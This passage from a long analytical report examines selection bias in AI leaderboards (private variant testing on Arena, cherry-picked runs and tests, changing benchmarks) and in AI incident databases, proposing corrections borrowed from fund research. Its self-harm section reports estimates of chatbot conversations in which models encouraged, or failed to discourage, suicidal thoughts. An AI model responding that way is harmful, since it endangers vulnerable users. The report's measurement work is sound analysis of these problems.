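The reply included a plan to mark a model's score as provisional if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label would stay until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. The rule that Arena introduced on 18 September 2025 is broader. It marks the score of any model that went through anonymous testing as "preliminary" until there are "enough" fresh votes, but doesn't give a number.

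Arena also tightened its conditions for listing models before their general release. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* required developers to confirm in writing that the tested model was identical to the one they would release, and to release it within two weeks. If the two turn out to differ, as happened with Llama 4, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version.

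The next table compares the five changes Singh and colleagues wanted with the October 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private variant's score, with no withdrawals | Only the developer receives the results, and it can withdraw a variant |
| Cap the number of private variants, for example at three at a time | Developers may test multiple variants if the site has capacity |
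| Retire equal proportions of proprietary and open models | No such requirement |
| Choose the battles that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for integrity and user experience |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

The operators have therefore reduced the illusory gain without revealing how many variants a developer tried. The missing trials are a large share of the total. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 400 public models and more than 300 tests of unreleased ones.

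### Hidden variants on fixed tests

Most leaderboards use fixed questions with known answers instead of votes, but a developer can still test many variants privately and submit the best. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) asked how many hidden variants would make luck a plausible explanation for a published lead.

The first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models by their average accuracy on six tests. In 391 of the 394 pairs examined of neighbouring models from different developers, the higher model's lead was too small to rule out chance, even without hidden variants. The lead in the typical pair was about a sixth of its standard error, so picking the model in 40th place over the one in 41st is close to picking at random.

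The leading model's advantage passed this first check. Under the main assumptions, it could also withstand 13 to 17 hidden variants, but not 27, the number Yang and Chen took from Meta's trials on Arena. They have no evidence that anyone used hidden variants on this leaderboard.

The calculation depends on how similar the variants are. On a fixed test they all face the same questions and make many of the same mistakes, so their errors are correlated and choosing among them gains less:

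illusory gain = m(N) × s × √(1 − r)

Here the variants have equal true ability, s is the standard error from the limited number of questions, and r is the correlation between the variants' scores. Yang and Chen measured a typical r of 0.46 among five versions of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. With that correlation, the best of 27 variants would score about 1.5 standard errors too high, compared with 2.0 if their errors were independent.

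That correlation is surprisingly low, because the same five versions gave matching results on most questions, with a correlation of 0.90 across all of them. But the score gave equal weight to two tests, although the mathematics test GSM8K had only 1,319 questions and MMLU had 14,042. A few lucky answers on GSM8K can therefore move the average, and that test accounted for 91% of the average's random variation. When Yang and Chen modeled chance as varying between whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92. A developer's likely gain from luck therefore depends on assumptions that outsiders can't easily check.

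Retesting the chosen variant requires new questions. It won partly because the old questions happened to suit it, so reusing them would favour it again.

### Choosing runs, settings and tests

A model's answers can vary from one run to the next, so a developer could also run the same model several times and publish the best result. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five runs will be about 1.7 points too high on average. In this case, anyone who repeats the test with the same questions can discover the excess.

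Many current models have a setting that controls how much computation they spend on an answer, and this setting has a real effect on their scores. In autumn 2026, Arena added Claude Opus 5.5 to its text leaderboard at the "high" setting, to its web development leaderboard at "max", and to its search leaderboard at "medium". The labels show the setting, but someone who quotes only the model's name will combine results from three settings. A customer who pays for a cheaper setting shouldn't expect the scores from the most expensive one.

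The choice of tests can matter more than private trials or removed models. For example, two models might have the same average score across nine tests, while the differences between them on individual tests have a standard deviation of 4 points. If one developer publishes only its three best comparisons, its model will appear to lead by about 4 points. The published scores would be accurate and repeatable, so readers would need the other six results to see that the models are equal on average. Developers have plenty of room for such choices, since 27 of the 63 results in the AI Index's table of capability tests were missing, although some of those gaps surely have innocent causes.

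### When the test itself changes

Organisers often replace a test once the best models get nearly everything right, because it no longer shows which of them is better. The new test makes the leaderboard more useful for choosing a model, but its scores cannot be compared with those from earlier years. The table shows invented scores for the best model in two successive years.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Average of all four | Average of tests 3 and 4 |
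|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 95 | 90 | 60 | 35 | 70 | 47.5 |
| Year two | 98 | 96 | 70 | 48 | 78 | 59 |

If the organisers drop the first two tests after year one, the published average falls from 70 to 59 although the model improved on every test. When the same tests are used in both years, the average rises by 8 points across all four tests and by 11.5 across the remaining two. Retiring solved tests makes progress look slower, whereas removing weak models raises the average. Different versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard have used MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, so comparing scores across versions requires the same care.

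A test can change while keeping its name. In October 2025, Arena removed prompts that merely looked like code from its coding category and applied the new rule to old votes as well. This keeps the series consistent, but scores saved before the change no longer match. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. The model had joined most of those leaderboards three weeks before that date. The changelog does not give a reason for the recalculation.

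Two changes in autumn 2026 corrected a selection effect in the scores themselves. Arena's leaderboard for agents had a measure called Steerability, the share of mistakes a model fixed after a user's correction. It ignored everything the model got right the first time. For example, over 1,000 turns, a model that made 100 mistakes and fixed 80 would score 80%, while one that made 20 and fixed 14 would score 70%, even though the first left 20 mistakes unfixed and the second only six.

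On 30 September, Arena began counting every turn it could judge. On 12 October, it made a similar change to its measure of how well models recover from failed computer commands, and many models' scores shifted. Arena promised to publish past scores recalculated under both new definitions. Until it does, a rise or fall in a score between September and October may reflect the new definition as much as any change in the model.

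## Whether rising incident counts mean rising danger

Arena could correct its Steerability score because it knew how many turns each model had taken. Nobody knows the equivalent number for AI incidents. Readers therefore have to do without it when they interpret the rise in the AI Incident Database (AIID) from 233 incidents for 2024 to 362 for 2025.

The ratio of the two counts is the product of three other ratios, for exposure, harm per unit of exposure and inclusion probability:

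count₂ ÷ count₁ = (exposure₂ ÷ exposure₁) × (harm rate₂ ÷ harm rate₁) × (inclusion₂ ÷ inclusion₁)

A low inclusion probability doesn't distort the ratio between two periods' incident counts if it stays constant, but any change in it changes the ratio proportionally. The AIID's count rose by 55%, so a 55% rise in inclusion probability would produce the whole increase even if use and safety had not changed. Raising the pass rate at each of the six filters from 60% to 64.6% would be enough to cause that rise in inclusion probability.

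"Danger" can mean total harm (the product of the first two factors) or harm per use (the second factor alone).

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate both for Americans' conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. No company publishes complete figures, so they combined several partial ones.

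The estimate of American chatbot users starts with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered about 140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were American, and ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots fell from about 75% to 60%. For January 2024, that gives 140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75, or about 34 million American users of all chatbots. The estimate assumes steady growth to fill in the missing months.

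OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, 34 million weekly users would include 51,000 such people. The weekly numbers add up to about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

For the harm rate, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that 60% of these conversations went badly through July 2025. They lowered this to 20% for August and September, after OpenAI released GPT-5, and to 8% from October, after OpenAI updated the model. The table applies these rates. The split of 2025 into three periods is a reconstruction from the same inputs.

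| Period | Relevant conversations | Assumed share harmful | Harmful conversations | Harmful per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million | 200,000 |
| January–July 2025 | 5.2 million | 60% | 3.1 million | 440,000 |
| August–September 2025 | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million | 240,000 |
| October–December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million | 120,000 |

Harm per conversation fell from 0.60 in 2024 to 0.33 in 2025, while total harm rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Mengesha and colleagues label this combination "mitigating", meaning exposure is growing but each exposure does less harm. Someone who cares about the number of people affected would still consider 2025 the worse year.

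On these assumptions, however, harmful conversations peaked in July 2025 and were less common at the end of the year than on average in 2024. The annual totals do not show this decline. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that, under their method, a spike followed by a reversal appears as change in a single direction.

Their estimates also make it possible to work out the third ratio, which is usually missing. Matching AIID entries rose from two to twelve, a factor of 6. Exposure tripled and harm per conversation fell by a factor of 0.56, so

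6 = 3 × 0.56 × 3.6

and the number of entries per harmful conversation rose 3.6-fold. Counting only the entries about individual people, which rose from two to six, it rose 1.8-fold. Either figure exceeds the 1.55 that would explain the AIID's whole increase. But lawsuits gave this subject unusual publicity, so coverage of other harms need not have grown as fast. The individual entries also mostly concern suicides and injuries, and part of the increase could mean that harmful conversations had become more likely to end in one.

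### How much depends on OpenAI's figures

To allow for error, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew random values within those ranges. This gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 9.8% to "escalating", in which harm per conversation rises too, and 31.6% to "unclassifiable". Mitigating is thus about six times as likely as escalating, but the ranges are rough judgements, and other analysts could reasonably choose wider ones.

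The random draws treat the four estimates as independent, which overstates the uncertainty from some errors. If the estimated number of users is too high, harm and exposure are both too high by the same proportion, so harm per conversation doesn't change. Errors in the 60% or the 8% don't cancel this way.

Those percentages are the weakest part of the calculation. They come from OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI reported some of the results only as charts or relative changes. It chose test conversations that were especially likely to produce bad answers, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". If every model's true rate were a tenth of its test rate, there would have been 240,000 harmful conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, which is the same proportional increase.

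The bias may differ between models, though. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built these tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally. This can make an older model look worse than it is. Suppose two models each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made of the first model's 100 failures, the first model fails every time and the second fails only about 10% of the time, although they are equally safe.

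The drop from 60% to 8% is a fall of 87%, but other measurements show smaller improvements. Clinicians who compared answers from the October model with those of the older GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesired ones, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, failures fell by 47% on one of OpenAI's self-harm tests and by 44% on another. OpenAI estimated that failures in real use fell by 65% over the same period. That estimate doesn't rely on hand-picked prompts, but the company's own systems produced it.

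OpenAI's rates may not hold for other companies. The next table tests this, assuming ChatGPT had three quarters of the relevant conversations in 2024 and two thirds in 2025. Every row has 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024, or 0.60 of the total.

| Assumption | Harmful conversations, 2025 | Share of relevant conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 4.0 million | 0.33 |
| Other companies' chatbots stay at 60% | 5.1 million | 0.42 |
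| All chatbots improve by only 52%, from August | 5.1 million | 0.42 |
| ChatGPT improves by only 52%, the others not at all | 5.8 million | 0.48 |

Harm per conversation falls in every row, but it falls by only a fifth in the last row, which is small compared with the errors that Mengesha and colleagues allow for. The increase in total harm gets larger in each test.

If OpenAI's rates for ChatGPT are right, the other chatbots would have had to give harmful answers in 68% of relevant conversations in 2025 to keep the average from falling, even if they had given none in 2024. That seems unlikely for general assistants such as Gemini, but less so for companion apps, which Mengesha and colleagues describe as designed to agree with their users. These apps are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known cases, so a separate estimate for teenagers could differ.

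Mengesha and colleagues also applied the 0.15% to both years, although OpenAI measured it in October 2025. A survey they cite found that 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. If users were also half as likely to discuss suicide in 2024, that year had only 2 million relevant conversations, of which 1.2 million were harmful. Total harm would then have more than tripled with no change in the harm rate.

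### An index for the whole industry

Trout and colleagues attempted something broader, an equivalent for generative AI of road deaths per mile driven. Their incident index averages four series, each set to 1 in 2023:

- AIID incidents that involve generative AI
- lawsuits over such systems, of which they counted 173 filed from 2023 to 2025
- OpenAI's figures for complaints it received under EU law, content it removed and child-abuse material it reported
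- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and reported child-abuse material

The usage index combines counts of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages to ChatGPT and tokens (the chunks of text that models process) with business spending on access to models. Spending has double weight to balance the consumer figures.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to 19.6% of their 2023 level.

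Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio without each series in turn, and then without each pair. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception left out both the AIID and the lawsuits, leaving only company figures, which lack a complete baseline for 2023. Recalculating this way is a good check on whether one odd series produced the result, but it cannot detect a bias that the AIID and the lawsuits share. Both depend on somebody making a failure public, and all 44 versions include at least one of them.

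If Trout and colleagues are right that growing underreporting outweighs the effect of extra public attention, real incidents grew faster than the index, and incidents per use actually fell by less than 80%. They would not have fallen at all if the share of incidents captured by the index in 2025 was only about a fifth of the share captured in 2023. Trout and colleagues do not estimate how far that share fell.

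The company figures may be biased the other way, since they include blocked abuse and rise when companies spend more on detection. A single decision can also greatly inflate them. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a feature that let search engines find shared chats, and the resulting bulk removal of links made up more than 80% of the content actions it took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues excluded these removals.

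The incident rate also depends heavily on the choice of denominator. The AIID's count of generative AI incidents roughly doubled while business spending grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell by 91%. OpenAI's moderation figures fell by only 12.5% relative to messages to ChatGPT. That comparison covers just 2024 to 2025, but it is the only one that takes both numbers from the same company. Token counts are an especially doubtful measure of use because newer models may process many times more text to answer the same question.

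Trout and colleagues conclude that use is growing much faster than incidents, but they call this "directional but not definitive", partly because they have only three annual data points. The index also does not measure severity. They report that the worst known cases went from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. If, for example, incidents per use fell by 80% while the average loss per incident rose sixfold, the loss per use would rise by 20%.

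### How attention moves between subjects

The OECD found that incidents have declined as a share of AI news. This measure, too, corrects for extra press attention only if that attention increases coverage of accidents and of other AI events in the same proportion.

Media attention is not that even. The OECD's study of media reports found that it shifts among subjects such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. In the self-harm case, for example, matching entries in the OECD's monitor rose from 8 to 77 while harmful conversations rose by a factor of 1.7, so entries per harmful conversation rose almost sixfold. Repeated entries account for some of that increase. But incidents as a whole did not take up a growing share of AI news over roughly the same period, so the extra attention to self-harm was not part of a general increase.

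Editors' choices also change which subjects appear to be growing. Of the 109 incidents that Atherton listed for February to April 2026, 22 are scams that use synthetic media, the largest group. Nine of these scams come from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, in the region where Atherton was searching for missed cases. Without them, there would be 13 scams, fewer than the 16 cases of political misinformation, at least one of which is also Bulgarian.

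The databases can in turn influence the press. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* describes one case. Atherton wrote on the AIID's blog that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud taking place on an industrial scale. Readers of such a story may notice and submit more deepfake scams, though nobody has measured whether they do.

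The AIID's yearly totals cover a changing mix of incidents as both attention and technology change. According to Booth, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often before 2023. Incidents with deepfake video have since outnumbered all three combined. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes around half of reported incidents to systems that generate images, video or voices.

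In the same tracker, the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. That share can fall even if AI systems break down as often as before. If such failures stayed at 50 a year while all other incidents rose from 50 to 150, their share would fall from 50% to 25%.

### What each side would need to show

For the rise from 233 to 362, the ratio formula sets a threshold for each claim about danger.

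| Claim about 2025 compared with 2024 | Condition |
|---|---|
| Total harm rose | Inclusion probability rose by less than 55%, or fell |
| Total harm fell | Inclusion probability rose by more than 55% |
| Harm per use rose | Exposure ratio × inclusion ratio is below 1.55 |
| Harm per use fell | Exposure ratio × inclusion ratio is above 1.55 |

The claim that total harm rose does not depend on exposure. It requires only evidence that coverage did not improve by more than half. That requirement is fairly modest for the database as a whole, but the self-harm entries do not meet it. For self-harm, the evidence that total harm rose comes from OpenAI's figures and the growth in users.

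The claim that AI has become more dangerous to use is harder to support where use has grown quickly. If exposure tripled, the inclusion probability would have to have fallen by almost half for the claim to hold. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting is growing, which would lower that probability. A researcher could test this by listing similar court cases from 2024 and 2025 and checking what share of each year's cases the AIID contains. If the share did not fall, the argument for increased danger would lose most of its force, at least for harms that reach the courts.

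Those who attribute the rise to growing use and attention have to measure both for the harm in question, and a measure of use can be very indirect. For deepfakes, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* counts the stars given to eight popular deepfake projects on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and halves the weight of old stars every two years. A star is more like a bookmark than a record of use, since someone who stars a project may never open it or may use it to make thousands of fakes.

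The same paper corrects for delay, exposure and attention, but concludes that such models are still not adequate for judging risk on their own. It recommends that panels of experts use them to decide which phase a harm has reached. In "rapid expansion", for example, incidents grow faster than use, while an "endemic" harm has settled at a persistently high rate. Experts can use knowledge that no database contains, but news coverage can influence them too, so a panel would have to explain why a burst of coverage had not swayed it.

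Better data could settle much of the disagreement about chatbots and self-harm. If OpenAI still has users' conversations and can protect their privacy, it could grade a random sample from each month since January 2024 using the same criteria. That would replace the assumed 60%, 20% and 8% with measured rates, and show whether the 0.15% also held in 2024. Google and the makers of companion apps would have to do the same before anyone could extend the result to their users.

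## Which fund-database corrections work for AI records

Researchers corrected fund databases using dated copies of the databases, the histories of closed funds, and filings that managers had made for other reasons. Some of this material exists for AI too, mostly for leaderboards and the AI Incident Database (AIID). Two methods from other fields, capture-recapture and bounds, are meant to account for cases that no record contains.

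### Entry dates and stored copies

Snapshots of the AIID can show when each entry was added. Incident numbers also help date entries, as fund numbers did. Incident 1604, the break-in at Hugging Face, dates from 11 July 2026. If the editors number incidents in order, they must have added Incident 1690 after that date, although its subject, the Kansas police lieutenant, was in the news in October 2022.

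Past versions of the OECD's monitor (AIM) are harder to reconstruct. The OECD is still reclassifying entries from before November 2024, so a copy made today does not show what the monitor contained two years ago. Anyone who wants to study its revisions would have to start saving copies now, and Mengesha and colleagues could download only 100 results at a time.

With entry dates, analysts could allow the same time for late additions to every year, but they would have to choose how long to wait. Allmendinger and colleagues pooled 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIM and the AIAAIC repository, and found when the harm began for 4,276 of them. Where both dates were known, the date listed in the database was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and for a quarter of these incidents the gap was more than about 485 days. An analyst who counts only incidents that entered within a year of the harm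 would lose more than a quarter of them, probably including many of the slow harms that are already scarce in the databases. Waiting three years would keep more, but at the end of 2026 the newest usable year would be 2023.

### Removed models and missing successes

Vendors fixed much of the survivorship bias in fund databases by keeping the histories of dead funds. A leaderboard operator can do the same by keeping every removed model's scores and marking the date of removal. This would matter on Arena, where Singh and colleagues found that most public models had become inactive.

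A retired model has no scores on newer prompts, much as a dead fund's record lacks its final returns. If the model is open-weight, the operator can fill the gap by running it on those prompts, because the files still exist. Nobody can do this for a proprietary model once its developer has shut it down.

Most entries that editors remove from incident databases are duplicates, and restoring them would make the count less accurate. A public log of every merger and withdrawal, with the reason for each, would be enough for researchers to follow the changes.

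Incident databases consist of failures, so their larger gap is the systems that worked, whereas early fund databases were missing the funds that failed. *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that people seldom report controls that held. Nobody can add these missing successes back one by one, so a correction has to use a measure of exposure instead.

### Filings and other outside lists

Fund researchers used compulsory filings to observe funds that were missing from the databases. American securities filings can't do this for AI incidents, because companies so rarely report incidents in them. It works better to use the press-based databases to find incidents missing from the filings.

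The filings also cover a narrow set of harms. In 6,771 of the 9,001 pooled incidents, no company that files with the US securities regulator provided or deployed the system. Malicious use accounts for 43% of all incidents but only 8% of those that Allmendinger and colleagues could match with filings, partly because many malicious-use incidents have no named responsible organisation.

Other lists are more promising, at least for particular harms. Mengesha and colleagues include vehicle crash filings, drug-safety registers and platforms' transparency reports among their examples of authoritative sources. Paeth and colleagues mention a Database of AI Litigation, which could be used for harms that reach the courts.

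| Outside list | What it could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reports to regulators | Self-driving cars and driver assistance | Covers only vehicles |
| Court records | False citations, wrongful arrests, injuries | Many victims cannot afford to sue |
| Insurance claims | Losses of insured businesses | Insurers keep most of them private |
| Platforms' transparency reports | Scams, abusive images and other banned content | Several users may report the same item, as Trout and colleagues warn |

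An outside list can show whether a database's coverage has changed, but the list has to be long. Suppose that a database contains a share p₁ of one year's court cases and p₂ of the next year's. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the number of cases needed in each year is about

n = 4 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Researchers need about 350 cases a year for this check if coverage rises from 10% to 15%, but nearly 4,000 if it rises from 1% to 1.5%, even though the proportional change is the same. The check is therefore hardest for the harms that databases cover worst.

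### Reweighting

Ter Horst and Verbeek used the histories of funds that stopped reporting to estimate a fund's chance of staying in the database, then reweighted the remaining funds. An AI failure that nobody reports has no such history, so analysts would need an outside list of failures to estimate the chance that a failure is included.

In an invented example, crash filings show that a database contains 60% of the crashes with injuries and 5% of the others. Dividing the number of entries in each group by that group's share gives an estimate of the actual number of crashes in the group.

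| | Entries | Share included | Estimated crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With injuries | 30 | 60% | 50 |
| Without injuries | 10 | 5% | 200 |

Crashes with injuries make up 75% of the entries but 20% of the estimated total. The estimate for minor crashes is uncertain because each minor-crash entry represents 20 crashes.

If the filings covered every crash, however, analysts could count crashes from the filings alone. The weights are useful only when an analyst derives them from filings that cover one state or year and applies them to another, which assumes that journalists and editors select crashes in the same way in both.

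Many records also lack the details needed to model reporting. *The Agent Incident Registry* does not code the language of its sources or the country of the incident, so nobody can weight its entries by either. One independent research site supplies the registry's largest block of sources, so a model of who reports would largely describe that site's reporting practices. Harms that never enter a database have no entries to reweight.

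### Estimating a total from two lists

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, tagging and releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018), which explains the method, notes that people have also used it to estimate the number of faults in software. It is called capture-recapture, and its simplest formula is

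estimated total = entries in list 1 × entries in list 2 ÷ entries in both

Suppose one database has 300 incidents, another has 500, and 150 are in both. The second database contains half of the first one's incidents. If it also contains half of all other incidents, its 500 entries are half of the total, so the total is 1,000. The two databases together hold 650 different incidents, so 350 are missing from both.

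The method assumes that an incident's presence in one list does not affect its chance of being in the other. Databases that rely on the same newspapers violate this assumption. In the next example, the press covers only half of 2,000 real incidents, and the famous incidents get much more coverage than the obscure ones.

| Incidents | Real number | In list 1 | In list 2 | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
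| Famous | 200 | 180 | 180 | 162 |
| Obscure, but in the press | 800 | 120 | 320 | 48 |
| Never in the press | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 300 | 500 | 210 |

The lists still contain 300 and 500 incidents, but they now share 210, so the estimate is 300 × 500 ÷ 210, or about 714. This is too low for two reasons. Even if fame made no difference and the lists shared only 150 incidents, the estimate would be 1,000, which is only the number of incidents that the press covered. Fame lowers the estimate from 1,000 to about 714 because both sets of editors find the same well-known cases.

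According to *From Incidents to Insights*, the AIID and the AIAAIC repository both draw mainly on news and trade media, and Paeth and colleagues say that AIM indexes similar reports. An aviation project had a more extreme overlap between its records. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) describes a plan to estimate missing accidents by comparing a corpus of records from many countries with two worldwide lists. The researchers dropped the plan because the corpus already included both lists, and they concluded that modelling the dependence would not solve the problem.

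Missed matches push the estimate the other way. If two databases share 150 incidents but the analyst recognises only 100 of them, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,500. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged their three databases, they set the software to keep records separate if a match was doubtful, because a wrong merger would erase an incident. That rule was sensible for building a list, but it would inflate a capture-recapture estimate.

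Differences in what the databases accept also distort the estimate. On 5 May 2024 the AIAAIC repository had 905 entries and the AIID had 657, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). If 400 were in both, the estimated total would be about 1,490, and if 200 were, about 2,970. But the AIAAIC repository also accepts controversies, some of which could never qualify for the AIID. Those entries would inflate the estimate because they would be treated as incidents the AIID had missed.

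The method would work better with lists from different sources, such as insurance claims and regulators' crash reports, and with separate estimates for serious and minor crashes. A third list would help researchers measure the dependence between the other two. It would not reveal harms missing from all three lists for the same reason, such as a biased refusal that the applicant never recognises as biased.

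Developers can use a related method within their own tests. The Good-Turing estimate, which needs only one list, puts the chance that the next test session will reveal a new type of failure at roughly

types of failure seen exactly once ÷ number of sessions

If 12 failure types each appear exactly once in 10,000 test sessions, the standard Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next session produces a new type is about 0.12%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that holds no matter when the developer stops testing. The Good-Turing estimate allows only one failure type per session, while the new method also allows several. Both methods need a rule for deciding when two failures are the same. They also need test sessions that resemble random draws from a population of tasks, and news reports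 do not resemble such draws.

### Bounds on the missing cases

Capture-recapture produces a single estimate and relies on a strong assumption. Manski's bounds avoid that assumption by giving a range. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* proposes using these bounds for AI incidents but does not calculate any. The paper is about whether failures do more harm when a system acts without human review, and bounds can show how complete a record must be to answer that question.

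Suppose that 40% of recorded failures caused serious harm when the system was highly automated, compared with 20% when a person reviewed its actions. Let u be the share of failures missing from the record, and assume it is the same for both. If none of the missing failures was serious, the true share is

recorded share × (1 − u)

If all of them were serious, it is higher by u.

| Missing from the record | Serious, highly automated | Serious, with human review | Difference in percentage points |
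|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36–46% | 18–28% | 8 to 28 |
| 20% | 32–52% | 16–36% | −4 to 36 |
| 90% | 4–94% | 2–92% | −88 to 92 |

If 10% of cases are missing, high automation is worse whatever those cases were like. If more than a sixth are missing, as is generally believed of AI incident databases, we cannot tell from the data alone which group is worse.

Researchers can now at least attempt the comparison. According to the paper, the AIID has no field for a system's level of automation, but the coding scheme of Allmendinger and colleagues includes whether a person reviewed the harmful act or could have stopped it.

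For a simple count of incidents, the lower bound is the number of records left after an analyst removes duplicates and false reports. There is no upper bound unless the analyst knows how many opportunities for harm there were.

An analyst can narrow the range by making a limited assumption about reporting. A formula in *AccretionLink* (2026), a privacy paper about how the selection of data affects guesses about people's traits, also fits incident records. Let r be the share of recorded failures that were serious, and let λ be how many times as likely a serious failure is to enter the record as a minor one. Then

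true share = r ÷ [λ + (1 − λ) × r]

If r is 30% and λ is between 2 and 10, the true share is between 4% and 18%. With 90% of failures missing and no assumption about λ, the same record gives a range of 3% to 93%. To use the narrower range, the analyst has to justify the limits of 2 and 10.

A similar range can be calculated for the 55% rise in the AIID's total for 2025. If coverage in 2025 was between 0.8 and 1.5 times its level in 2024, real incidents rose by between 4% and 94%.

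### Where funds are a poor guide

Hedge fund records differ from AI incident records in ways that a better database would not fix. A fund that reports monthly should produce twelve returns a year, so a missing one leaves a visible gap. An AI system with no recorded incident in March may have worked perfectly, or it may have harmed people who told nobody. Regulators can also at least partly count the population of funds, whereas no register lists every use of AI.

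A hedge fund investor normally can't lose more than the whole investment, which limits how much one missing fund can change the average. If 999 funds earn 6% and a missing one loses everything, including it lowers the average by about 0.11 percentage points. But if 99 AI incidents have one victim each and another has 10,000, leaving out the large one reduces the recorded number of victims by 99%. Mengesha and colleagues found a similar problem in records of chatbots and self-harm, where two entries contained nearly all the recorded harm. A correction for the average incident would be of little use in such a case, because the total depends on whether the database includes a few extreme events.

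Fund managers list their funds to attract investors, but a company gains nothing similar from an entry in an incident database. Criminals have even less reason to report their activity. Mengesha and colleagues point out that attackers do not declare what they do and that failed attacks go unreported. They could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams with their framework.

These objections rule out applying the size of a fund correction, such as the 4.4 percentage points that Jorion and Schwarz found, to AI records. They are also strong reasons not to estimate the total amount of harm. They apply much less to using entry dates and snapshots, which show how a record changed even if its entries have no common unit.

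A search of preprints in December 2026 found no study that had applied the fund corrections or capture-recapture to counts of AI incidents, though journals may contain one. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 1993 epidemiology article on capture-recapture to support separating exposure from the rate of harm, but they do not use the method. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) applies the idea of survivorship bias from finance to tests of financial AI, rather than to incident counts. It warns that these tests often cover companies that are still listed and leave out bankrupt ones, which can make a model's investment advice look better than it is.

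### Leaderboards are the closest match

A leaderboard provides most of the data that fund researchers had to work with. Its models are scored on the same scale, anyone can count the models, and their developers want to be listed. A developer that tests several variants privately and enters the best one behaves much like a manager who starts several funds and lists the successful ones.

Researchers have also published corrections for leaderboards. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, correct for the luck of whichever model finishes first. They use SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks on which their copy of the leaderboard had 173 models. Their method has four steps:

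1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and rank all the models on them.
2. Subtract the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn tasks.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(268 ÷ 500), or 0.73, because luck matters less with 500 tasks than with 268.

Each draw uses fewer than 500 tasks so that small gaps between nearly equal models, which may be due to luck, do not decide which model wins. The correction lowers the score of the two models tied for first place from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on the leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. The test cannot reliably rank the 13 models in the leading group.

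Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the first-place score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Xu and colleagues tested the correction by choosing the winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring that winner on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Fund researchers rarely had such a direct test, since nobody can rerun a year's markets. A longer benchmark would also reduce the inflation in the winner's score, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

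The correction uses only the models on the leaderboard, so it does not cover variants that a developer tested but never entered. It also assumes the set of models was fixed in advance, but developers often adjust a system repeatedly after seeing its scores. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a consistent upward bias when people tune a system this way and report the winning score.

To correct for hidden variants, an operator needs to know how many there were and how similar their scores were. Yang and Chen suggest that operators ask developers for the number of candidates and a record showing that they settled the list of candidates before seeing any benchmark results. A number alone would be hard to verify on a fixed test that developers can run privately.

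Arena is in a better position than fund vendors because the private trials take place on its own site. Vendors never received the returns of funds that managers tried out and closed, but Arena collected the votes on each private variant, so it could calculate the effect of private selection for every developer without asking any for more data.

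## What compulsory reporting changes

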